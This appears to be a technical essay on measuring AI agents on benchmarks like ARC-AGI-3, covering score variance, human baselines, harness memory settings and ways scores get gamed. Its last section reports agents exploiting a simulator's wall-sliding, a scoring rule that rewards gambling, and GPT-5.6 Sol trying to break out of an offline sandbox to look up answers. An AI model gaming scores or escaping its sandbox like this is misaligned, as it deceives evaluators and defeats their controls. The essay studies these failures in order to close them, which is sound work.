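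But Soft SPL can give too much credit for partial progress. A robot that walks straight towards the refrigerator and gives up halfway scores 0.5, the same as one that reaches the refrigerator by a path twice as long as necessary. Soft SPL also barely distinguishes between stopping just inside the permitted distance and just outside it, so it can hide an agent's failure to recognise its goal. It is most useful during development, as an extra figure beside SPL and the success rate.

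Soft SPL doesn't fix the comparison between datasets either, since a wasted metre still lowers the score more on a short path than on a long one. Batra and colleagues point out that the same problem arises between parts of a single dataset. In the Habitat challenge, shortest paths ranged from 1 to 30 metres, so a different mix of episodes could raise or lower SPL without any change in the agent. Reporting SPL separately for short, medium and long paths would make this visible.

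RHAE can be distorted in the same way, as the example with three wasted moves showed. It handles near misses somewhat better, because a game with several levels gives partial credit for partial progress. Within a level, though, an agent one move from the end gets the same 0 as one that never understood the controls.

### How much SPL varies by chance

Batra and colleagues illustrate the variance problem with a robot that follows nearly the same path every time. Because its movements are slightly unreliable, it sometimes stops just inside the permitted distance and sometimes just outside, so its score jumps between a high value and 0.

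The size of this effect is easy to derive. Suppose that every successful episode has the same efficiency $e$ and that each episode succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. (Here $p$ is a probability, not a path length.) The episode score $X$ is then $e$ with probability $p$, and 0 otherwise. Its average is $ep$ and the average of its square is $e^2p$, so its variance is

$$\text{Var}(X)=e^2p-(ep)^2=e^2p(1-p)$$

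Averaging over $N$ episodes divides the variance by $N$:

$$\text{Var}(\text{SPL})=\frac{e^2p(1-p)}{N}$$

With an efficiency of 0.8, a success probability of 0.5 and 100 episodes, the expected SPL is 0.40. The variance is 0.64 × 0.25 / 100 = 0.0016, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.04. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 0.32 to 0.48.

That is wider than many reported improvements. If two agents like this one each play their own 100 episodes, the standard error of the difference is about 0.057, so a gap of up to 0.11 could easily be due to chance. Halving the standard error takes four times as many episodes.

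Batra and colleagues' expression gives a different answer because it multiplies $p(1-p)$ by the square of the average SPL, where it should use the square of the efficiency, and doesn't divide by the number of episodes. In the example it gives 0.04, which is 25 times the correct variance of the average. Their warning still holds, but an evaluator who used their expression to plan a test would run far too many episodes.

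In real tests, the efficiency of successful episodes varies too. If it has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and an average of $e$, the variance of an episode score becomes

$$e^2p(1-p)+p\sigma^2$$

With a $\sigma$ of 0.2, the second term adds 0.02 to the 0.16 in the example, so most of the noise in SPL comes from whether the agent succeeds and very little from the quality of its route. But at a success probability of 0.98, the first term falls to about 0.013 and the second rises to 0.039. Evaluators of strong agents can therefore learn more from the spread of efficiencies than from the few failures.

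### Games as the unit of uncertainty

These formulas assume that episodes are independent, but a hundred episodes in the same two buildings mostly show how the agent performs there. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recommends resampling whatever unit varies. Repeating the same game shows how much a system's results vary between runs, while adding new games shows whether the result holds more widely.

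A common way to resample is the *bootstrap*. The evaluator draws games at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set has as many games as the original, and then recalculates the score. After the evaluator repeats this thousands of times, the middle 95% of the recalculated scores form an interval. The levels of a game have to be drawn together, because an agent that fails level 3 can't attempt level 4. Treating 183 levels as 183 independent results would make the interval far too narrow.

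*OPINE-World* shows how much the choice of analysis matters with only 25 games. With Claude Opus 4.8, the full agent scored 78.4% (standard error 6.3 points), while a version without the component that directs its exploration scored 58.2% (standard error 8.3 points). If the results are treated as two unrelated samples, the 20.2-point difference has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so it could be due to chance.

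But both versions played the same games, and a game that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. If the evaluator subtracts the scores game by game and averages the differences, the standard error falls to 5.9 points. The 95% interval for the improvement is then roughly 8 to 32 points, which makes chance a much less likely explanation. *OPINE-World* compares level completion the same way and reports that the full agent's completion rate was 18.6 percentage points higher, with a bootstrap interval of 8 to 31.

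Running every game once doesn't capture another source of chance, the variation between runs of the same system. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) describes two runs of DreamTeam, a group of cooperating language-model agents, with identical settings. The average scores were almost the same, 38.1% and 38.7%, though the second figure uses partial results for 18 games that were still in progress. Among the seven games that finished in both runs, the score for r11l rose from 47.6% to 88.6%, while the score for sb26 fell from 94.0% to 48.0%.

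The weighting of levels partly explains these swings. DreamTeam completed only the first four of r11l's six levels in the first run, which capped its score at 10/21, or 47.6%. The last two levels carry more than half the weight, so one missed insight late in a game can halve the score for that game. The close match between the two averages was partly luck. If the other 18 games vary as much between runs as these seven, two 25-game runs will typically differ by about 5 points.

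Researchers sometimes limit the effect of extreme results with an *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters and averages the rest. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* mentions it as one of the tools that Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2021 for reinforcement-learning tests with few runs. Using an interquartile mean makes the average more stable but removes the worst failures. Leaving out the six highest and six lowest game scores of *OPINE-World*'s agent raises its average from 78.4% to 90.8%. Four of the six low scores omitted are below 30%, and a reader who wants to know whether the system can handle unfamiliar games should probably see them.

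Another of those tools, the *performance profile*, keeps them. It shows the share of games on which the agent reached each possible score. It would show that *OPINE-World*'s agent scored above 30% on 84% of games, above 80% on 68%, and 100% on 48%.

### Noise in the human baseline

The baseline is also uncertain, because it comes from the players who finished each game, out of only about ten who tried it. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people finished.

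In the earlier example, the six finishers took 20, 24, 30, 36, 40 and 60 actions, and the baseline was 36. An agent that also took 36 actions would score 100% on the level. If the slowest finisher had given up, the baseline would have been 30, the median of the remaining five. One person giving up would therefore have lowered the agent's score by 31 points, to 69%.

Resampling the six finishers gives a rough range for the baseline, which falls between 24 and 40 actions in about 93% of the possible resamples. An agent that took 48 actions has an official score of 56%, but its score would vary from 25% to 69% across that range. Squaring widens the range, because a 10% error in the baseline becomes an error of about 20% in the score.

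Much of this noise averages out over a whole benchmark. If it typically shifted each game's score by 15 points up or down, independently of the other games, the average over 55 games would shift by only about 2 points. But the scores for single games, which researchers often cite as examples of what a system can or can't do, would remain very uncertain.

Adding more games won't remove an error that all the games share, such as baselines set by testers who were unusually good at puzzles. Baseline errors matter less for ranking AI systems than for claiming that a system has passed human level. All the systems are scored against the same baselines, so a baseline that is too generous helps most of them and changes their order relatively little.

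Baselines are less noisy when people already know what to do. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how well agents operate the components of software interfaces, originally used one person's recordings as its baseline, and two more people later repeated a sample of the tasks. On average, each person took 1.05 times as many actions as the median of the others, while agents took between 1.27 and 3.02 times the human count on the tasks they solved. Everyone recorded each task twice and kept the shorter successful attempt, which reduced the variation further. A few people may be enough to set a baseline for tasks like these, but first-time players of a game without instructions probably differ much more from one another.

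An evaluator can include the baseline's uncertainty in the bootstrap by resampling the players of each game as well as the games. Each player's levels should stay together, and players who failed should stay in the sample because they affect the number of finishers. ARC Prize has released the records needed to do this for the public games. With only two or three finishers, the method understates the uncertainty, so it's better to print their action counts and let readers see how little data is behind the baseline.

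### What to publish with the score

Some benchmarks avoid a combined score. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, reports efficiency separately from the pass rate. It calculates efficiency only on successful episodes, and it compares each one with the shortest permitted solution to the same task before averaging. Averaging first could be misleading. If an agent solved only the easy tasks, in an average of 6 steps, and the shortest solutions to all the tasks averaged 10 steps, dividing one average by the other would make the agent look more efficient than the best possible solution.

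*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) summarises efficiency by reporting the median ratio of the agent's steps to a person's on the tasks the agent solved, and the shares of those successes that took no more than one, two and three times the human steps. In the five-level example, A would have a median ratio of 2, with none of its successes within the human step count and all within twice that. B and C would each have a median ratio of 1. Together with completion rates of 100%, 80% and 60%, these figures describe all three agents without anyone having to choose an exponent.

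A benchmark that does publish a combined score should print these figures next to it:

- the share of games and levels completed, and how many attempts the cut-off ended
- the median action ratio on completed levels, without a cap
- a 95% interval from resampling games or buildings, and the variation between repeated runs if there were any
- for comparisons between systems, the interval for the difference on the same games
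- the number of people who finished each level, and the range of scores that other plausible baselines would give

It also needs to state which version of the formula and which versions of the games it used. On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize changed the cap and the baseline and republished 15 of the public games. *Workspace Optimization* finds that the total human baseline for those games rose by 11.3%, from 9,215 actions to 10,253. The baseline rose by 62% for the game sc25 and fell by 36% for su15. With squaring, a 62% higher baseline multiplies a score below the cap by up to 2.6, even if the agent takes the same number of actions. The content of some games changed too, so a difference between scores from before and after that date is weak evidence of whether the agents improved.

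## Setting the agent's memory, tools and instructions

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best of the four leading models that ARC Prize tested scored 0.50%. By November, a model had reached 100%. Better models explain much of this rise, but the harness also changed, which affected what the models could remember between moves. Memory matters a great deal in a test of learning, because a player who forgets what a button did has to use another move to find out.

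### The minimal harness at launch

The launch scores were 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for Grok 4.20. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that every model got the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt told the model that it was playing a game and should try to win, that the last action in its reply would be carried out, and that it would see its whole reply again on the next turn.

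ARC Prize wanted to measure the model, not the ingenuity of the people who build the software around it (the harness). With enough human advice in the harness, a model can score higher on these games without getting better at anything else. The foundation also wanted the model to start with no knowledge of the games, like a member of the public arriving at the testing centre. It expects that a truly general system won't need task-specific help.

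It also had some experimental evidence. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tested them on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University built one that lets the model search its record of past moves by writing Python code, instead of rereading dozens of large grids. On a variant of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with Duke's. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

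ARC Prize concluded that success with a specially engineered harness on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. These two results only partly support that. The Duke harness did carry over to tr87, which was not among the three games the researchers worked from, but it didn't carry over to bp35. The experiment is better evidence for ARC Prize's other conclusion, that the models could read the grids and use the controls. Opus 4.6 scored 0% on tr87 without the harness, even though it evidently had most of what it needed to win.

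Scores stayed low through the spring. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's study of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. ARC Prize attributed these scores to three recurring reasoning errors. In July, OpenAI found that the low scores also had another cause.

### Two settings that tripled a score

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the easier public ones. These scores puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics and beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. Its staff looked through the recorded games and found that the official harness made the model forget in two ways.

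After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, the text it writes before replying. Sol still had its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters. One picture of the game has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells. At one character per cell, the record holds at most 42 pictures, and it covers fewer moves if some of them produce animations. Level 6 of vc33 takes about 50 moves even for someone who knows the solution, so the harness could drop the start of a level before the model finished it.

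OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning in the conversation from move to move. The other, called *compaction*, replaces an overlong conversation with a summary. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before each move. In one game it finished all six levels, although no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

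OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result, and the combined 25-point gain doesn't show how much each setting contributed. But both conditions used the same model, and neither setting contains any advice about the games, so the low score had partly measured how well Sol could play with its memory repeatedly erased.

In ARC Prize's defense, Sol was told in the prompt that its whole reply would come back on the next turn, so it could have kept its reasoning by writing it there. ARC Prize regards deciding what to write down as part of the test. But OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before they reply and to rely on that reasoning staying available. A model trained this way may leave its best ideas out of the visible reply even if it is capable of taking notes.

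François Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He allowed general-purpose settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to all of a provider's customers. He said that letting providers use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but he found this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost clearly.

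The headline comparison in that article is also flawed, because it sets Sol's 38.3% on the public games against Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the harder semi-private ones. In the official harness, Sol's semi-private score was about 59% of its public score. If the same proportion held with the new settings, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, well below Opus 5. This estimate is crude, but it shows that the two published scores aren't enough to determine which model was ahead.

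### Letting the model write a program of the game

Other developers went further and gave models tools. In Schema, a harness that Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe in detail, the model writes a program that predicts what each action will do. It then works in a loop:

1. The model writes or revises the program, which turns the picture into objects and rules.
2. The harness replays every recorded move through the program and lists the predictions that were wrong.
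3. The model chooses a goal, and a search procedure looks for a sequence of actions that reaches it inside the program. This uses no moves in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops at the first result that the program did not predict.

In level 3 of ls20, for instance, the program predicted that a key would stay orange when the player moved, but the key turned blue. The harness cancelled the rest of the plan and showed the model the mismatch. The model then added a rule about colour changes and checked the revised program against all 139 moves recorded so far.

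Zeng and colleagues tested Sol at its maximum reasoning setting both in Schema and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can keep notes and run code but lacks Schema's procedure for testing predictions. Together with the earlier results, this gives four scores for one model on the same 25 public games:

| What Sol could use | Score on the public games | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness: past moves and brief notes | 13.3% | ARC Prize |
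| Private reasoning kept, long history summarised | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Codex: lasting notes and code | 62.3% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Schema: a tested program of the game, with search | 96.7% | Zeng and colleagues |

Different teams did the runs, so differences of a few points would mean little, but 83 points is far too much for that to explain. Other models also scored higher in Schema. Claude Fable 5 went from 58.7% in its own coding harness, Claude Code, to 99.2% in Schema, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from 45.4% to 86.1%.

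For the headline scores in Schema's first release in July, Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result, as they state in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The later paper reports scores for each model on its own.

Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Schema one at a time to find out which ones mattered, and ran Opus 4.8 on the ten public games with the longest human baselines.

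| Version of Schema | Score on ten long games |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without checking the program against past moves | 62.3% |
| Without tools for searching ahead | 59.2% |
| With rules written in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

The largest loss came from letting plans continue after something unexpected happened. In level 2 of ls20, the agent wrongly assumed it could refuel at the same station more than once. It continued for 42 actions after the first sign of trouble, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. In that version, 58% of all actions across the ten games came after a failed prediction in the same plan.

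The result for searching ahead suggests that an action count measures planning as well as learning. On entering level 5 of ls20, the agent without search tools had a program that reproduced all 252 transitions it was checked against. The agent had therefore learned the game about as well as its past moves could show, but it worked out the route by hand and took 233 actions. The complete version took 65. Under RHAE, which squares the ratio of action counts, the faster run would score up to about 13 times as much for the level, and most of that difference appears to come from better planning.

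Schema also improved GPT-6 Astra's results on two other benchmarks, which is evidence against ARC Prize's concern that harnesses help only on the games their designers had in mind. DiG-bench consists of text games with hidden rules and a limited number of lives. At a medium reasoning setting, Astra won 11 of the 21 public games and lost 96 lives in the basic harness. In Schema, it won 19 games and lost 34 lives. MazeBench is a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms with 100 gems to collect. After 20,673 actions, Astra had found 30 gems in Schema and 23 in Codex. However, all three benchmarks are games with clear rules, and Zeng and colleagues wrote a separate adapter for each.

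Zeng and colleagues list five other systems like Schema from between May and August 2026, including OPINE-World and NVIDIA's NOOA. Each combines a program that simulates the game with feedback and planning. The Duke team developed its harness into PRO-LONG, which keeps a complete record of what the model saw and did and lets the model query that record with code. Models in PRO-LONG sometimes later write a simulator too. The news site Paktechstan reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the PRO-LONG paper won first place in the paper track of the 2026 competition.

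ARC Prize tested Astra in PRO-LONG, where it built a small software library for some games. In tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize points out that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so these results reflect a model and its tools together.

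Almost all the scores for such systems come from the 25 public games. The models probably did not see these games in training, because the training data for Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Sol ends before the benchmark's release. But a developer can still study the games and tailor a harness to them. The annual Kaggle competition is a better test because ARC Prize scores the entries on hidden games.

Tufa Labs won that competition with 72.56%. ARC Prize describes its earlier prize winner, The Duck, as treating each game as a coding problem. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56% on Kaggle's public leaderboard, the provisional ranking that entrants see during the contest. Frieder's system runs an open model on a single graphics processor without internet access. Each agent tests its guesses with short batches of actions, then writes confirmed rules, rejected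 guesses and useful scripts to files that remain when its context fills up.

So notes and code can help on hidden games too, but these entries don't show how much they help on their own, because the developers also tuned the models. One of Frieder's selected submissions switched after six hours to weights trained by reinforcement learning, and he attributes his results to the combination of many such choices.

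### Two official scores for each model

In September 2026 ARC Prize began publishing two results per model. It tested GPT-6 Astra in a *Standard harness*, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, and in a *Provider Adapter*, which keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises long conversations. On the semi-private games, Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Across all runs, including those on public games, ARC Prize found that the adapter was about 3.7 times faster.

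The results at different reasoning settings suggest why the Standard harness held Astra back:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard harness, the low reasoning setting scored worse than no reasoning. One possible explanation is that a model with private reasoning switched off has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At the low setting, some of that thinking moves into private text, which the harness discards. With the adapter, which keeps both, the dip disappears. ARC Prize doesn't offer this explanation, and other differences between the settings could be responsible. An evaluator who had tested only the Standard harness might have concluded that reasoning harms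 learning.

At the higher settings, Astra got round much of the problem by taking notes in a shorthand it invented for each game. One entry, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", described a planned series of changes to coloured mechanisms. Another recorded the turn number, the player's position, which way it was facing, and that it was carrying nothing. Such notes help to explain how Astra could reach 62.7% in a harness where earlier models had scored almost nothing.

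This is the history of the semi-private scores so far. The figures for Opus 4.8, Sol and Opus 5 come from the summary by Zeng and colleagues, and those from October onwards come from ARC Prize's list of results and Paktechstan's report on the results the foundation released in December.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
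| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

(ARC Prize's list gives a single figure per model. Fable's 97.7% is presumably an adapter score, because it differs from the 81.2% reported for the Standard harness.)

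The choice of harness changes which model comes first. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness but trails it by 2 with the adapter. Gemini 4 Argon is 31 points behind Fable in the Standard harness and level with it with the adapter. The Standard scores alone make these models look very different in how well they learn, while the adapter scores alone make them look nearly the same.

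The table also shows real progress between models. Scores in the minimal setup rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months, and better memory features can't explain that rise if the harness still didn't provide them. The adapter scores are a poor measure of progress since September because they had little room left to rise.

### Whether to tell the model that moves count

Instructions are part of the test conditions too. OpenAI notes that the models are not told how they will be scored and can't see their score as they play. They see only the picture and the level they have reached. The official prompt includes an instruction to win but nothing about using few moves.

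A model that isn't told its score depends on the number of moves could score lower for reasons unrelated to learning. Suppose the human baseline on a level is 20 moves. A model could think for a long time and finish in 20, or try things out and finish in 40. If it knows only that it should win, the second approach is sensible, yet it scores 25% instead of 100%. A model that doesn't try to limit its moves may also reach ARC Prize's cut-off at five times the baseline, which it has no way of knowing about, and lose the chance to score on every later level.

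One argument for not telling the agent to save moves is that people outside a laboratory are rarely told which resource to save. Someone who understands a game tends not to wander about in it, so an agent that understands the game should need few moves anyway. Astra's results fit this, since it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on nearly every level, apparently without being told to economise. A warning might even do harm if it led a model to save moves by exploring too little, and so to misunderstand the game.

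The human players' bonus depended on how many games they solved, not on how few moves they used. If an evaluator tells the models to save moves, people need the same instruction before their move counts can serve as a fair baseline.

Zeng and colleagues define the agent's objective as completing the task with as few interactions as possible. Harnesses can differ in whether their prompts include this objective, and the difference can go unnoticed. If a harness's prompt includes it and the official prompt doesn't, some of the harness's advantage may come from that one sentence.

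For a new benchmark, it seems better to tell every test-taker that using fewer moves earns a higher score. Otherwise the score partly measures whether they guessed that efficiency counts. The exact formula can stay private, since knowing the level weights or the cap helps more with gaming the score than with learning the game. For an existing benchmark, it would be worth running the same model on the same games with and without the instruction about using fewer moves. If the scores barely change, the old results can stand.

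### The same interface, or each system as people use it

ARC Prize says its Standard harness shows how models compare when they all get the same minimal interface and have to decide for themselves what to remember. Its Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model performs with the memory features its provider built for it. OpenAI thinks people comparing models should rely on the second kind of test, because it matches what customers use.

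The argument for a common interface is that it leaves providers less room to raise their scores with better software. It also makes results comparable over time. If a provider improves its summarising feature and its model together, an adapter score can't show how much each contributed. Adapters are also hard to inspect, because ARC Prize can't see the private reasoning that Astra's adapter preserves.

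Giving every model the same interface handicaps some more than others. Taking away retained reasoning lowered Argon's score by about 48 points and Fable 5.2's by about 16. The Standard harness measures both learning and the habit of writing useful notes in the visible reply, and providers have trained that habit into their models to different degrees.

The interface is also less uniform than it looks. *ARC-AGI-3* concedes that a model could be using its own tools behind the provider's interface, where the tester can't see them. It also predicts that the best ideas from outside harnesses will move behind the interface, as chain-of-thought reasoning did when it went from a prompting technique to part of OpenAI's o1. Retained reasoning has followed much the same path. A rule that allows any technique inside the provider's system but forbids the same technique outside it will therefore need frequent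 revision.

Comparing a model with people is a reason to keep its reasoning between actions. A human tester doesn't forget what she was thinking after every key press, so a harness that erases the model's reasoning tests it under a condition that no person faced. But the testers couldn't write code to simulate the task and search thousands of positions, so a score from Schema or PRO-LONG doesn't show that the model alone learns as quickly as a person. It may still be the right score for someone who will use the model with those tools.

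Chollet's rule, which allows general features but bars anything built for the benchmark, is workable for a public leaderboard. Schema would probably break it, because its adapter for ARC-AGI-3 includes specific support for click coordinates and level resets. But someone who wants to know the most that a model can do should test it with the strongest tools available, including custom ones. A model that scores low in a bare harness may learn much faster once a developer has spent a few weeks building a harness for it. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on the semi-private games in May, and by the autumn it scored 86.1% on the public games in Schema with the same weights. The public games are easier, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

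## Finding and closing the ways to game the score

Gaming a score means raising it without raising the ability it is meant to measure. This can happen unintentionally. A system trained to get a high score will learn to exploit mistakes in the simulator if they help, and a researcher who restarts a crashed run may inflate the result without noticing. Replacing moves with computation differs from these cases because the rules of ARC-AGI-3 openly allow it.

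### Sliding along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested whether scores from a navigation simulator hold up on a real robot. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, in three layouts of increasing difficulty, and scanned each layout to make a simulated copy. They then trained nine navigation models with different sensors and training settings. Each model made the same five trips three times in each layout, both on a small wheeled robot and in the simulated copy, for a total of 810 runs. The robot runs took about 40 hours, while the simulated runs took less than a minute.

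For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the models' simulated and real scores. A correlation of 1 would mean the simulator predicts the differences between models perfectly, and 0 would mean it doesn't predict them at all. The correlation was 0.603 for SPL and only 0.18 for the success rate when the simulator was set up much as it had been for the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a navigation contest.

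Much of the problem came from collisions. A real robot stops when it hits a wall, but the simulated one slid along it. The simulator also recorded each move as a straight line from start to end, even if that line passed through an obstacle. Suppose a single move takes the robot 10 centimetres along one side of a box, round the corner, and 10 centimetres along the next side. The robot has travelled 20 centimetres, but only about 14 count towards its path length. Some agents learned to exploit this, and their recorded paths were shorter than the shortest possible route. SPL's cap at 1 hides such paths, because they get the same score as a perfect route.

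Kadian and colleagues changed the simulator so that they could turn sliding off, which made its scores much better predictors:

| Simulator setting | Correlation for SPL | Correlation for success rate | Pairs of models in the wrong order by SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding on | 0.603 | 0.18 | 9 of 36 |
| Sliding off | 0.875 | 0.844 | 5 of 36 |

With nine models, these correlations are imprecise. The 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9 for the 0.603 and from 0.5 to 0.97 for the 0.875. The 0.875 is probably somewhat too high, since Kadian and colleagues searched for the settings that gave the highest correlation for these same models and rooms. The correlation for the success rate jumped because, with sliding on, nearly every model had succeeded almost every time in simulation, so the success rate couldn't separate good models from bad ones.

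On scans of homes, offices and other buildings, the three models trained with sliding averaged an SPL of 0.61 with it on and 0.34 with it off. The six trained without it fell less, from 0.63 to 0.46. So sliding reduced the effect of clumsy driving and raised scores even for models that had no chance to learn to exploit it.

A high SPL therefore shows that an agent is efficient under the simulator's rules, which may differ from those of a real building. The agent that Wijmans and colleagues trained in the same simulator presumably reached its SPL of 0.948 with sliding available. The score still has some value. In the lab room, the model with the highest simulated SPL under the challenge settings (0.81) also had the highest real SPL (0.74).

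Later researchers adopted the fix. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) turns sliding off and fails any episode with more than 40 collisions. An evaluator who doesn't know a simulator's faults can calculate the efficiency ratio without its cap and look for values above 1 that the stopping distance can't explain. Plotting those paths on the floor plan then shows whether they go through walls.

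### Gambling on a quick success

The formula itself can reward the wrong behaviour, even in a faultless simulator. Suppose that the human baseline for a level is 20 actions. A careful agent always needs 40, so its RHAE for the level is (20/40)² = 0.25. A gambler needs 20 actions with probability 0.4 and 80 otherwise. Its expected score is

$$0.4\left(\frac{20}{20}\right)^2+0.6\left(\frac{20}{80}\right)^2=0.4+0.0375\approx 0.44$$

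even though it uses 56 actions on average, 40% more than the careful agent.

| | Careful agent | Gambler |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of actions | 40 | 56 |
| Average squared ratio | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Average plain ratio | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Baseline divided by average actions | 0.50 | 0.36 |

These scores favor gambling because $1/a$ and $1/a^2$ are convex functions of the action count $a$, so their curves flatten as $a$ grows. Going from 40 actions to 20 gains 0.75 points under the squared ratio, while going from 40 to 80 loses only 0.19. Dropping the square reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it, so SPL has the same weakness. To tie with the careful agent, the gambler needs its lucky result only 20% of the time under the squared ratio, 33% under the plain ratio, and 67% if the evaluator compares average action counts.

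In a game without instructions, a gambler might act on its first guess about the rules, while a careful agent spends a few moves testing the guess. Even if the gambler failed the level whenever it guessed wrong, it would still average 0.40 on that level. Under RHAE, a wrong guess would also lose it every later level, which makes gambling less attractive early in a game.

Because level scores are capped, gambling lowers the average score of an agent near human level. An agent that always takes 20 actions scores 1. One that takes 10 or 30 with equal probability has the same average action count but scores 1.15 or 0.44, an average of 0.80. The formula therefore rewards gambling mainly in agents much slower than people, and a developer who trains a weak agent on the score may teach it to guess.

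An evaluator can't identify a gambler from a single run, because a lucky 20-action run looks the same as a skilful one. After several runs, the evaluator can compare the agent's average score with the score for its average action count. Both are 0.25 for the careful agent, but the gambler's average score is 0.44, while the score for its average action count is (20/56)² = 0.13.

The evaluator can remove the incentive by dividing the agent's actions by the baseline for each level and run, averaging these ratios, and only then inverting the result. The gambler's average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8, so it scores 0.36, while the careful agent scores 0.50. However, one very slow level can dominate the average, and the evaluator has to assign an action count to unfinished levels, such as five times the baseline. Using the median action count instead would not solve the problem, because a gambler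 that got lucky 60% of the time would have a median of 20 actions, and its bad runs would not affect its score.

### Replaying known solutions

A program can get a perfect score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying the human recordings that ARC Prize released, so a perfect score on them doesn't necessarily show that a system learns new skills quickly. A language model could do something similar if it had seen solutions in training, found them online, or received notes from someone.

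Notes from one model can help another a great deal. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% on the public games after learning from the manuals of an agent running on GPT-5.6. Bedi presents this as a demonstration of agents learning from each other, which is reasonable to study, but the result isn't a first-exposure score. Seven of the ten runs on Bedi's scoreboard carry verified ARC scorecards, which can confirm that an agent finished the levels in a given number of actions but not that it did so without prior help.

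Agents may also look for answers without being told to. 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which the developer Jeremy Berman gave models a coding environment with no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get out of this environment to search for answers online in 7 of its 25 sessions, while Claude Opus 5 never did. If Berman had left the network on, some of Sol's scores might have measured how well it searches the web.

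Evaluators can block most of these routes by cutting off the network and starting every game with an empty memory. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), a study in which models write their own game-playing software, does both. It also sets aside 20 of the public games for testing and gives the models feedback only on the other five while they develop the software. This protects against tuning the software to the test, but the 20 games are still public and may have been in the models' training data.

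Wiping an agent's memory between games is a stricter condition than the human testers faced. They played about nine games in a session, so by the fifth they knew that the first level is usually a tutorial and that the controls differ between games. An agent that carries general lessons from one game to the next isn't obviously cheating, but its score then depends on the number and order of the games, so the evaluator should report both.

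### Training on lookalike tasks

A developer can prepare a model for a private test without seeing it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could work on the older ARC-AGI puzzles. A model generates new puzzles in the same style and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles. If the private test resembles the public one, some of the generated puzzles will be close to the private ones, and the model will have much less to work out during the test.

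ARC Prize's evidence that models had become familiar with its puzzles comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model receives the puzzles as grids of digits, while ARC's website shows each digit as a colour. The choice of colours is arbitrary, and the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC-AGI. Yet the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. If it had matched ten colours to ten digits at random, it would have got both right about once in 90 tries.

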